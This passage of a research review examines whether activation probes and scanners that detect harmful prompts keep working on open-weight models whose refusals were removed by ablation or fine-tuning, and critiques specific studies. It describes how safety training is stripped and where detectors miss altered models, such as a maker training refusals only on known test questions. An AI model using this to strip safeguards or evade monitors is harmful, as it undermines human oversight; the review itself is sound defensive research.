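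Latent Guard also did worse on data unlike its 200 examples. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the Qwen2 version recognised 34.0% of unsafe prompts and 80.1% of safe ones, compared with 47.2% and 92.6% for Llama Guard. On sexual content from a moderation dataset published by OpenAI, it recognised 21.5%, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard. Adding a few examples from the same category to the harmful cluster raised Latent Guard's figure to 94.1%. The poor results may be partly because harmfulness directions vary between kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the cosine similarity between the direction for hate, harassment and violence and those for other categories averaged only 0.6, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions.

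These weaknesses exist before anyone alters the monitored model. A detector that survives uncensoring keeps them.

### Training on 50 to 400 harmful examples

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness score survives fine-tuning. They steered the models against the refusal direction to get compliant answers to harmful instructions, then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 of these instruction-answer pairs, training them only to predict the answers. The tuned models began to accept harmful instructions they hadn't seen in training. The harmfulness score of those instructions barely changed, regardless of the number of training pairs, so Latent Guard would still have flagged them.

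This is good evidence that a model can learn to comply without losing its representation of harm, but weaker evidence that an old detector would keep working. The description of the experiment doesn't specify whether the cluster centres came from the original model or the tuned one. If they came from the tuned one, the result shows that the signal still exists but doesn't show whether the old detector can still read it. The scores are also reported only for harmful instructions, so the test would have missed any extra false alarms from Latent Guard if tuning had raised the scores of harmless instructions. Because the score is averaged over every layer, a large change in a few layers might hardly affect it.

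An appendix to the same paper suggests that tuning may leave the refusal signal in place, along with the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues took the harmful instructions that a tuned model now accepted and compared their activations at the end of the template with those of accepted harmless instructions. If tuning had erased the refusal signal, steering harmless instructions along the difference between the two groups should no longer have caused refusals. It still produced high refusal rates, which were only slightly lower when the model had seen more training examples.

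So the refusal representation largely survived too, and fine-tuning may instead have changed how the model responds to it. Harmful instructions already differ from harmless ones along the refusal direction, yet the tuned model answers them. Steering adds the direction at every token of the instruction, which may push the model harder than a harmful prompt does by itself. If so, the tuned model can still refuse but needs a stronger signal. Zhao and colleagues' broader explanation is that fine-tuning may mainly affect the surface style of responses.

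A probe that reads refusal could therefore also keep working after narrow fine-tuning, even though ablation would make it fail. An operator can't conclude that a probe reads harmfulness just because it still works on a fine-tuned copy.

The steering result also doesn't show whether the refusal direction changed. Joad and colleagues found many different directions that trigger refusal, so the direction could turn a long way and still give the same steering result. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) measured the angle in three models during instruction tuning and found that the direction turned in all of them, mostly early in training. A probe fixed to the original direction would therefore detect less of the signal, even if the new direction still causes refusals.

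### Other models and other training answers

Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning was narrow, with at most 400 examples, all of one kind, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that are now several generations old. The source of the training answers may matter even more. Once its refusals are suppressed, a model already assigns fairly high probability to its own answers, so training on them may need to change little except whether it complies. Answers from another source also teach a new vocabulary, length and format, which could change the activations for reasons unrelated to harm.

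*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) gives some evidence that the training data matters. It ranked training examples by how much they were likely to damage a model's safety. Tuning Llama models on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples left the representations of harmful prompts close to the original, while tuning on the 1,000 highest-ranked ones shifted them markedly. The damaging examples tended to have long, point-by-point answers, so format could be part of the cause. Makers of released models can use broader data than Zhao and colleagues did, though in at least one such model, DarkIdol, the geometry stayed intact.

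Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained linear probes on the activations of six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful requests with answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, and applied the old probes unchanged. After 100 examples, the models refused almost nothing, but the probes' AUC was still between 0.750 and 0.995 in 72 measurements. The probes could therefore still detect the signal, though in some cases much less well.

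These figures are somewhat inflated because Lee and colleagues tested each probe on its training prompts, changing only the activations, which came from the tuned model. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of about 0.84 on the same task, and the probes scored below that in five of the 72 measurements.

With its original threshold, the probe did much worse, classifying at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 measurements. Accuracy was lower where the scores had moved further from their original values (rank correlation −0.80). These are cases of displaced thresholds, as in the earlier invented example.

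Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts from the tuned model. On four of the models, accuracy then ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. The test set held 200 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, so flagging every prompt would have scored 0.67. Resetting the threshold therefore worked well in some cases and failed in others, and an operator needs at least a few labelled harmful prompts to tell which.

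The scores moved a lot here but only a little in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The outside answers may explain the difference, but the two studies also differ in their models, their probes and how they combine layers. Nobody has varied only the source of the answers, so the cause remains uncertain.

Refitting the probes worked far more reliably. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on 300 harmful examples, after which the models complied with 97 to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests. New probes trained on the tuned models still had an AUC above 0.97 in the late layers, almost the same as probes trained on the originals. However, the harmfulness direction had rotated by an average of 54.4° across five tuned models, and by 72° in Llama-3.2-3B.

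These angles give a rough estimate of how much separation an old probe would lose. If the harmful and harmless averages stay the same distance apart but the line between them turns by an angle θ, a probe along the old line keeps a fraction cos θ of its separation, assuming equal spread in every direction. With an original separation of 3.6, a turn of 54.4° leaves 2.1, and a turn of 72° leaves 1.1. The AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.93 for the smaller turn and 0.78 for the larger, which is within the range that Lee and colleagues measured.

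Tian and colleagues' probes read the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal, which complicates comparing the two results. Tian and colleagues' "harmfulness direction" may therefore contain a good deal of refusal, and that refusal may account for some of the turn. A harmfulness direction read at the end of the instruction could still be more stable. Tian and colleagues' result does apply to the many detectors that read the final token, including Messenger's.

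The harm signal may be so hard to remove because the model learns it in pretraining, before it learns to refuse. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that probes can already read harmfulness in pretrained models, while the refusal signal is stronger in chat models. Fine-tuning on a few hundred compliant answers would create little pressure to remove something the model learned from a vast body of text.

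### A shift that a harm detector can miss

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a way to detect whether someone has mixed harmful examples into a model's fine-tuning data. It reports a visible change in activations when only 1% of the examples are harmful, whereas Zhao and colleagues used entirely harmful sets. This seems at first to contradict the finding that the harmfulness signal barely changes.

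CANARY runs the same prompts through the original model and the tuned copy and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many simpler features, and removes features associated with style. The score is the squared length of what remains. The method requires a trusted copy of the original model but no labelled prompts.

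Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on medical advice, some of it harmful. CANARY separated the contaminated copies from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000 at every contamination rate from 1% to 20%. A method that looked for harmful output detected nothing at rates below 7.5%. When the model was tuned on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens, CANARY's AUC was about 0.5, which is chance, so it wasn't simply detecting that a model had been fine-tuned.

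The evidence is weaker for other models and methods. The abstract claims perfect detection at 1% across four architectures, but the 1% result comes from the one small model. At 5% contamination, the AUC was about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B. It was also only 0.82 to 0.86 when Parekh tuned the small Qwen model with a rank-4 adapter, which restricts how far the weights can change. The gap between contaminated and clean scores grew only from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination to 3.67 at 20%, although the paper's formula for the detection limit assumes that the shift is proportional to the contamination. CANARY may therefore respond partly to something other than the amount of harmful data.

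Even if the 1% result holds, it is compatible with a stable harmfulness score, because CANARY measures how far activations move and a harm detector measures movement in one direction. Let v be the harmfulness direction, scaled to length one, and let Δh be the change in an activation. Any change can be written as

Δh = a v + q,

where a is the movement along v and q is at right angles to it. The squared length of the change is

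|Δh|² = a² + |q|².

A harmfulness probe along v measures only a, while CANARY's score, apart from its filtering, includes both a and q. If a is zero and q is large, CANARY raises an alarm but the probe's output doesn't change. This can easily happen when activations have thousands of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a shift in a random direction would typically have a component along v of about 1/64 of its length. Real shifts aren't random, but there is no particular reason for training that rewards compliance or bad medical advice to push activations along the line between harmful and harmless requests.

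The same equation explains the shifted thresholds, which occur when *a* has the same non-zero value for every prompt. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts changes only if the two groups move by different amounts along *v*.

As with ablation, later layers can turn a change perpendicular to the probe's direction into one that alters the probe's score. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) examined the part of each harm category's signal that is perpendicular to the general harm direction. Adding this part at one layer could strengthen the general harm signal in later layers.

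CANARY can't replace a jailbreak detector, because it compares two models rather than assessing requests, and in Parekh's tests jailbreak prompts tended to get low scores. A host could use it to detect that a model has changed and that the harm detector therefore needs checking. This would help most when the host doesn't know it is running an altered copy, provided it still has the original to compare.

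## A scan of fourteen released models

Messenger measured models that other people had released, whereas the researchers in the fine-tuning experiments altered the models themselves. He built a tool called the Activation-based Model Scanner and ran it on 14 open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters: seven chat models, two pretrained models and five uncensored ones. Nine of the 14 belong to Meta's Llama family, three to Google's Gemma, and one each to Qwen and Mistral.

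The scanner runs a fixed set of test prompts through a downloaded model to check whether its safety training seems intact. The method comes from *AASE* (2026), which describes a detector that uses probes to flag individual requests while a model is running. That detector caught 88% of harmful inputs, compared with 50% for Llama Guard 3, though its rate depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. Messenger's scan includes no such test on individual requests.

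The scanner is meant to detect altered models, so it has failed if an uncensored model passes. But the same result is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a jailbreak detector on that model, because it means that harmful and harmless requests still produce different activations.

### How the scanner works

Messenger wrote 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, prompt injection and refusal. The harmful-content pairs include a question about hacking into someone's bank account and one about setting up your own. The prompt-injection pairs match attempts to override the model's instructions with ordinary requests, such as summarising a document. The refusal pairs include a command to write malware that steals personal data and one to write code that organises personal files. Despite their name, the refusal pairs are a second set of harmful and harmless requests, and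 don't measure whether the model refuses. Their published examples are commands, while those for harmful content are questions.

A full scan passes these 96 prompts through the model once, without generating answers, and takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre GPU. For each concept, the scanner reads the final token's activation in every layer between 40% and 80% of the network's depth. At each layer it computes the difference-of-means direction and the separation along it, then keeps the layer with the largest separation. A separation above 3.5 is a pass, 2.0 to 3.5 is a warning, and anything below 2.0 is critical. The lowest of the three concepts' separations determines the model's overall rating. Messenger set the upper cut-off so that ablated models, which scored 3.3 in his early measurements, would get a warning.

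If the user has a trusted copy of the model that the download is supposed to be, the scanner can also compare the two models' directions. The cosine between the directions must be above 0.8, and the models' separations must differ by less than 20%.

The separation check refits the direction for every model, so it tests only whether a signal still exists. The direction comparison gives some evidence on whether an old probe could still read that signal. Neither check applies an old probe or alarm threshold to the altered model, so the scan can't show directly how well an existing detector would perform.

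It is unclear whether the scanner wraps its prompts in a chat template. Messenger mentions templates only for a separate compliance test, and his example code for reading activations passes the bare prompt to the model. If the scan also used bare prompts, it read activations at the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that they group by whether the instruction is harmful. The scan's directions would then probably track harmfulness more than refusal, although Messenger often calls them refusal directions.

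For the compliance test, Messenger gave each model 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, covering nine categories. A program searched the first 250 characters of each answer for stock refusal phrases and labelled the answer a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The published compliance rates are consistent with counting each partial answer as half a compliant one. The table shows these rates next to the separation on the harmful-content pairs, with Messenger's 95% intervals.

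| Model | Type | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Chat | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| DarkIdol 1.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Uncensored, fine-tuned | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chat | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Chat | 4.80 | 2.87–8.01 | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chat | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
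| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Chat | 4.55 | 3.23–6.70 | 57% |
| Ablated Gemma 2 9B | Uncensored, ablated | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| Ablated Llama 3.1 8B | Uncensored, ablated | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Chat | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Uncensored, fine-tuned | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | 82% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | Uncensored, fine-tuned | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
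| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pretrained | 0.48 | 0.52–1.63 | 88% |

Messenger sorts the models without working refusals into four groups. In the pretrained and Dolphin models, separation was very low. In the ablated Llama, separation fell and the direction turned. In the ablated Gemma, the direction turned somewhat but separation held up. He reports that neither changed in DarkIdol.

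### Dolphin and the pretrained models

Messenger attributes the low scores of the Dolphin and pretrained models to a lack of safety training. He argues that a model without this training never learns to represent harmful and harmless content in distinct regions of its activation space. The Llama results fit this account, since the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.69 and its chat version scored 5.67.

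An appendix to the same paper gives results that fit less well. It covers a partly different set of models, including pretrained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and lists all three concepts.

| Model | Harmful content | Prompt injection | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 0.69 | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 5.67 | 3.78 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ablated | 3.33 | 4.32 | 5.96 |
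| Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32 | 4.45 | 4.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | 2.75 | 5.02 | 3.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 4.95 | 5.71 | 4.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | 5.29 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 4.66 | 6.08 | 5.85 |

The pretrained Gemma separates the harmful-content pairs slightly better than the chat version and would pass the scan, so the separation in Gemma can't depend on safety training. The pretrained Qwen is in between. Only the pretrained Llama models score as Messenger's explanation predicts, and they are the only pretrained models among his main 14. Even their low scores may come from a weakness in the difference-of-means method, since other researchers have built accurate harm probes on pretrained models.

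Dolphin 2.9 is also less of an exception than its headline score suggests. It scored 1.32 on the harmful-content pairs but 4.05 on the refusal pairs, which also contrast harmful with harmless requests. It therefore represents the difference between them, at least for some kinds of request or some phrasings. The scanner still rates it critical because the lowest concept score determines the rating.

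Messenger compared Dolphin 2.9's direction with that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the official chat model, and found a cosine of 0.38. He wrongly attributes this low figure to Dolphin's makers having trained it from scratch on filtered data. Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes report in *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b*, the model's documentation page, that they fine-tuned all the weights of Meta's pretrained Llama 3 8B for two and a half days on eight GPUs. Messenger himself describes Dolphin as a fine-tune of a pretrained model elsewhere in his paper.

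Dolphin 2.9 doesn't descend from the official chat model, so the cosine of 0.38 reflects differences between two courses of training, not damage that one did to the other. There is also no evidence for what Messenger calls a collapse in Dolphin's separation. Dolphin's parent was a pretrained Llama, and the closest pretrained model in the scan, from the 3.1 release, scored only 0.69 on the same pairs. If that parent was similar, Dolphin's separation rose a little during training. On the refusal pairs it would have risen a lot, from about 1.6 to 4.05, even though Hartford and colleagues had filtered what they call "alignment" out of the data.

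### Why the two ablated models differ

Ablation removed much more of the separation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than in Gemma 2 9B. Llama's separation on the harmful-content pairs fell from 5.67 to 3.33. The maker of the ablated Llama, mlabonne, edited the weights in the standard way and did no further training.

These figures understate the loss at a fixed layer, because the scanner selects the best layer for each model separately. At the parent's best layer, Messenger found that separation had fallen to 2.42 and that the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.55. Across layers from 20% to 90% of the network's depth, the cosine averaged 0.45, with a low of 0.30 at layer 21. Designers normally choose a detector's layer using the original model, so 2.42 is the more relevant figure for a detector built for that model.

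Separation was 4.54 in IlyaGusev's ablated Gemma, compared with 4.66 in the parent. At the parent's best layer in the comparison of directions, separation fell from 4.70 to 4.01. The cosine averaged 0.84 and never fell below 0.70. Even so, the ablated copy complied with all 20 harmful requests, while the parent's compliance rate was 5%. Messenger's abstract compares the Llama pair's lowest cosine, 0.30, with the Gemma pair's average. This exaggerates the difference between the models, because the Llama pair's average is 0.45.

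Gemma 2's architecture may account for part of the gap. In Llama, the output of each layer's components goes straight into the residual stream. Gemma 2 first passes it through a normalisation step called RMSNorm, which rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. If o is the output before this step and g the list of gains, coordinate i becomes

gᵢoᵢ / √(mean of the squared coordinates of o).

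Editing the weights can make o perpendicular to the refusal direction r, but the gains can undo this. Suppose r points along (1, 1) and a component writes (1, −1), which has no part along r. With gains of 2 and 1, the vector becomes proportional to (2, −1), which does have a part along r, so the edit fails to remove the direction completely. In notes on the model, IlyaGusev says these extra normalisation steps are why editing the weights worked differently from deleting the direction while the model runs.

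Messenger concludes that the two makers used different procedures under the same name. The passages he quotes from IlyaGusev allow another reading, that IlyaGusev used much the same procedure and the model's architecture made it less complete. According to the notes, the only major difference from the code for Llama is a rescaling of the embedding layer, where tokens first become vectors.

Based on the algebra of deletion, the two results may differ only in degree. If deletion is the only change and activations have equal spread in all directions, the separation along a refitted difference-of-means direction is the original separation multiplied by the cosine between the old and new directions. That cosine equals √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the parent's harm direction and r. For Llama, the cosine between old and new directions is 0.55, so the predicted separation is 5.67 × 0.55,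 or 3.1, and Messenger measured 2.42. For Gemma, the cosine is 0.83, so the predicted separation is 4.70 × 0.83, or 3.9, and he measured 4.01. The prediction is close for Gemma and somewhat too high for Llama, where later layers may have reduced the separation further.

On this account, c would be about 0.84 in Llama and 0.56 in Gemma. The ablated Gemma may have kept more of its signal because its harm direction overlapped less with the refusal direction. An incomplete deletion could produce a similar result. Two models, each compared at one layer, aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

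Messenger says that the direction comparison catches the ablated Gemma, but the model should pass under his stated rule. Its cosine of 0.83 is above the 0.8 limit, and its drop in separation of about 15% is below the 20% limit. He justifies the failing grade by citing lower cosines at other layers, although the rule applies at the layer the scanner selects. The documentation for the released *AMS* software gives the cosine limit as 0.7, and the ablated Gemma's cosine was at least 0.70 at every layer Messenger tested.

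### DarkIdol

DarkIdol is the best example in the scan of a model that lost its refusals but kept its harm signal. Its separation is 5.45, close to the 5.67 of its parent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it stayed above 4.0 at every layer Messenger tested, from 20% to 90% of the network's depth. Yet DarkIdol complied with 97% of the harmful requests. Its maker, aifeifei798, reports in *DarkIdol-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-1.0-Uncensored* that this version, 1.2, refused only one of 520 test questions. The maker also recommends a system prompt that presents every question as material for a film script, which may have contributed to that result.

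Messenger states that DarkIdol kept both its direction and its separation, and that neither of his checks can detect it. However, he gives no cosine for DarkIdol. His table of direction comparisons covers the two ablated models and Dolphin 2.9, and his layer-by-layer comparison covers only the ablated pair from each family. The separation doesn't show whether the direction changed. In Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the signal survived but its direction turned by 54.4° on average, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.58, well below Messenger's limit. DarkIdol's direction may have turned too. If so, the comparison would detect the model, but a probe carried over from its parent would lose part of its signal.

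It is also unclear how DarkIdol's maker removed the refusals. Messenger suggests preference training that mainly changed the output, tuning of only the last layers, or training that made the model follow instructions too readily, but he says he verified none of these. The page by aifeifei798 mentions a readjusted "module combination", which may mean the maker merged several models. Without knowing the method, we can't tell how many other uncensored models resemble DarkIdol.

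CANARY might detect this kind of change, but Parekh tested it on copies fine-tuned for the experiment, so its performance on DarkIdol is unknown.

### How reliable the scores are

Because sixteen pairs are a small sample, Messenger estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the separation 1,000 times, each time using 16 pairs drawn at random from the original 16, with repeats allowed. Across all models and concepts, the resulting 95% intervals had a median width of 3.36, more than twice the width of the warning band (2.0 to 3.5). Of the 42 intervals, 26 include the pass mark of 3.5, so a different choice of prompts could have changed many of the ratings.

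The overlapping intervals of the ablated Llama and its parent don't rule out a real drop. Both models received the same prompts, so much of the variation from the choice of prompts could cancel out in a direct comparison. Messenger doesn't report an interval for the difference.

High scores are also biased upward, because the scanner finds the direction and the best layer on the same prompts it uses to measure separation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score of 8.37 is above the top of its interval. Even a model that didn't distinguish harmful from harmless requests would score above zero, since the averages of any two small groups of prompts differ by chance and the direction follows that difference. Messenger could avoid this by choosing the direction on some pairs and scoring it on others. He recommends using the lower end of the interval instead, but only two of the seven chat models would pass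 by that standard.

Compression affects the separation much less than the choice of prompts does. In an earlier round of tests, storing the weights at 4-bit precision lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's separation only from 5.67 to 5.42, and Dolphin 2.9's stayed at 1.32. This matters because many of the uncensored models on Hugging Face are compressed copies.

The separation predicts compliance only loosely. Across the 14 models, those with higher separation tended to comply less (correlation −0.546, p = 0.043). The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, is −0.423 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Using the lowest of the three concepts, as the scanner's overall rating does, gives weaker correlations that are also not significant. The result also depends partly on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has an inflated score. Leaving it out weakens the correlation in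 the table to about −0.47 (p ≈ 0.10). Several of the models are copies or close relatives of one another, so the true uncertainty is larger than the p-values suggest.

Among the uncensored models, there is no sign that lower separation goes with more compliance. The two Dolphin models had separations below 1.4 and complied with 82% and 95% of the requests. DarkIdol and the two ablated models had separations between 3.33 and 5.45 and complied with 93 to 100%. The overall correlation comes mostly from the difference between ordinary chat models and models that began without safety training.

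Messenger's cross-validation shows the same pattern. He left out one model at a time, recalculated the cut-offs from the other 13, and used them to classify the model he had left out. This put 10 of the 14 models (71%) in the expected category. The four errors were Mistral and all three models whose makers had altered a finished chat model. The ablated Llama got a more severe rating than expected, which its 93% compliance arguably justifies, but the ablated Gemma and DarkIdol passed. The scanner was therefore least reliable on altered chat models, which a host would most want to detect.

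Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 1.39 and complied with 95% of the requests, much like Dolphin. Messenger counts this as a success for the scanner because the "instruct" label could mislead users into thinking the model is safe. But Mistral had said the model had no moderation mechanisms, so the low score isn't evidence of tampering. Without a trusted copy for comparison, the scanner can't distinguish a model that has lost its safety training from one that never had much.

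The compliance rates also have problems. A search for stock refusal phrases can miss an unusually worded refusal, and it counts irrelevant text as compliance. This matters most for the pretrained models, which may continue a harmful question without answering it. Messenger says spot checks confirmed the labels, but some rates for chat models look high. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 57% of the requests in his test, whereas the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied refused nearly all of 100 requests from the same benchmark. With only 20 requests per model, a rate near 57% also has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The very high rates for the uncensored models are less doubtful, especially for the ablated Gemma, because its parent model almost always refused in the same test.

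### From the preprint to the published paper

*AMS* (2026), the April 2026 preprint that introduced the scanner, made a broader claim, presenting it as a way to verify whether a model is safe to deploy. According to the abstract, safe models have separations of 4 to 8, while models with removed or degraded safety training fall below 2. The abstract's results include two exceptions, an ablated Llama at 3.33 and DarkIdol, which "unexpectedly passed". *AMS* suggests that DarkIdol was either mislabeled or made with a technique that preserves the geometry of the activations.

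Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026), which announced the software 17 days later, omitted DarkIdol. It said the geometric structure collapses when someone removes safety training, whether by fine-tuning, ablation or training on unfiltered data. It also said the scan works without sending a prompt, but the scan does run prompts through the model, without generating answers.

Messenger is considerably more cautious in the version published in the journal *IEEE Access*, and no longer treats a pass as proof that a model is safe. The abstract of that version states that some alterations collapse or rotate the structure while others leave it intact. Messenger also added the compliance test, which makes a wrong label an unlikely explanation for the DarkIdol result, and the ablated Gemma, which became a second clear miss. Both versions cover 14 "configurations", but the sets differ. The preprint's set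 includes different levels of compression, and two uncensored models from its results, Lexi and LLama-3-8b-Uncensored, are not among the published 14.

The paper still contains some of the older claims. One figure shows every model classified correctly at any pass mark from 3.5 to 4.5, which can't be true of the published set of 14 models because DarkIdol scored 5.45.

Messenger now recommends following the scan with a test of the model's behavior. His test of 20 requests took two to three minutes per model, compared with 10 to 40 seconds for the scan, but it sorted the 14 models more cleanly. Six chat models complied with at most 57% of the requests, and the other eight, including DarkIdol and the ablated Gemma, complied with at least 75%. But a maker could hide an alteration by training the model to refuse well-known test questions, which is Messenger's main reason for examining activations.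 A host could make that harder by writing its own questions and keeping them private.

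## Detectors run on models with their refusals removed

Messenger's scanner refits its direction for every model, so its results can't show whether a detector built on a chat model transfers to an uncensored copy. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested this transfer on released ablated models, and the detector ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as on the original chat models. No published study appears to have tested transfer to released fine-tuned models such as Dolphin, so the evidence for those is indirect.

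### A chat model's probe on its ablated copy

Llorente-Saguer used models from four families, with about a billion parameters or fewer, and three larger Qwen3.5 models. Each came in a pretrained, a chat and an ablated version, and the ablated ones were public releases from the Hugging Face account huihui-ai. The probe was the difference between the mean activations for 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. For each coordinate of the activation, it used the largest value across the prompt's tokens, rather than the last token's value or an average. The prompts had no chat template because pretrained models don't use one. The probe used the layer that worked best in the pretrained version.

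The test set held 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones, including 250 that look dangerous. The table gives the AUC, then the share of harmful prompts the probe caught when it falsely flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

| Family | Chat probe on chat model | Chat probe on ablated copy | Refitted probe on ablated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.975 / 64.3% | 0.963 / 51.6% | 0.961 / 51.0% |
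| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.987 / 82.1% | 0.985 / 79.7% | 0.984 / 78.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.988 / 82.7% | 0.988 / 74.9% | 0.988 / 70.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.979 / 75.1% | 0.974 / 69.1% | 0.977 / 71.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.993 / 87.0% | 0.991 / 84.3% | 0.991 / 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.994 / 90.7% | 0.993 / 87.8% | 0.991 / 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.995 / 89.3% | 0.993 / 85.5% | 0.991 / 84.6% |

After ablation, the detection rate fell in all seven pairs, by between 2 and 13 percentage points. The AUC never fell by more than 0.012, so the AUC alone understates the harm. Refitting the probe didn't recover the loss. In five of the seven pairs, the original probe had a higher detection rate than the refitted one, roughly as expected from the algebra of deletion for a difference-of-means probe.

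Llorente-Saguer calculated these detection rates using a new threshold for each model, set at the score that 1% of that model's harmless test prompts exceeded. The results therefore support the claim that the old probe still detects the signal, but they don't show whether the old alarm threshold still works. One percent of 750 prompts is only seven or eight, so differences of a few points between columns could be noise.

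The probe did better than the angles between directions would suggest. In Llama, its AUC stayed at 0.988 even though the ablated copy's own direction lay 42° from the chat model's. If activations had equal spread in every direction, that angle would have cut the AUC to about 0.95. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a probe can point well away from the new difference of means and still rank prompts correctly.

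Some of the high AUC probably comes from vocabulary, which ablation can't change. More than half of the harmful test prompts came from AdvBench, a list of blunt harmful instructions, and two thirds of the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks. The probe's training examples came from the same two sources. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier that only counts words separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUC of 0.992. It is harder to separate requests in HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful behaviour, from the harmless prompts that look dangerous. Probes refitted on the four smallest ablated models did so with AUCs of 0.943 to 0.983, so the signal doesn't depend entirely on the easy pairing. The old probe's results aren't reported separately for this comparison.

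Llorente-Saguer also ran three text classifiers on the same prompts. At a 1% false alarm rate, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of the harmful prompts, WildGuard caught 99.6%, and ShieldGemma caught only 30.4%. A more carefully optimised version of the probe averaged 79.7% across the 12 smaller models. The three classifiers have 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and ablating the monitored model doesn't affect them.

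### Where the probe reads

Taking the largest value over all the tokens may have protected this probe, because the refusal direction that makers of uncensored models delete usually comes from the end of the chat template, just before the model answers. Llorente-Saguer used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute a direction at that position in the four small chat models, removed it from the activations at that layer, and fitted new probes to what remained.

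The AUC of probes that read the template's final token fell by 0.19 to 0.40. In Llama it fell from 0.999 to 0.601. The AUC of probes that took the largest values over a bare prompt changed by at most 0.010, and the difference between the harmful and harmless averages kept at least 99% of its length. In the earlier formula, this means √(1 − c²) was at least 0.99, so the cosine c between the harm direction and the deleted direction was at most about 0.14.

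This test simulates ablation on chat models. It is severe for the final-token probe because the deleted direction came from the same place that probe reads. Real ablated models have usually lost a direction taken from one middle layer, which may overlap less with a probe elsewhere. The simulation also omits the effects of altered layers on later ones. In the released ablated copies, the harm direction turned by 11° to 42°, whereas a deletion that leaves 99% of its length would turn it by no more than about 8°. Sampling error may explain some of the difference.

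This result is a problem for detector designers because probes at the final token of the template work well on unaltered chat models. They caught 90.8% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 81.3% for probes that took the largest values over a bare prompt. A designer who tests only on the parent model would therefore choose the position where ablation is most likely to disrupt the signal. No one has yet published a test of whether such a probe, trained on a chat model, still works on a released ablated copy.

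*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) had earlier read the last token of ablated models, but fitted a separate detector to each model. The detector needs no harmful examples. It finds the direction along which the activations of 200 harmless prompts vary most, measures the angle between that direction and each new prompt's activation, and flags prompts whose angle is unusual. The AUC was 0.952 on the ablated Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.950 on its chat parent. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 0.937 on the ablated model and 0.942 on the chat parent.

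A difference in punctuation could account for much of this. In the later paper, Llorente-Saguer noted that all AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and most Alpaca prompts don't, and that this alone separates the two sets with an AUC above 0.99. He stripped the punctuation in that study, but the earlier one used the same two sets and its description of the data doesn't mention this step. If every harmful prompt ended in a full stop token, that would also explain why the harmful prompts' angles varied only about a ninth as much as the harmless ones'. The earlier study is therefore weak evidence that a harm signal survives at the last token.

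### Fine-tuned models

Lee and colleagues came closest to a direct test on fine-tuned uncensored models, but they made the altered copies themselves. Their main experiment tested the probes on the same prompts used to train them. In a follow-up with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained the probe on 400 prompts and tested it on 400 others. On three fine-tuned copies, the original probe's AUC was between 0.824 and 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a classifier that counts words. So the probe still worked on new prompts, though its lowest score was barely above the word-counting classifier's.

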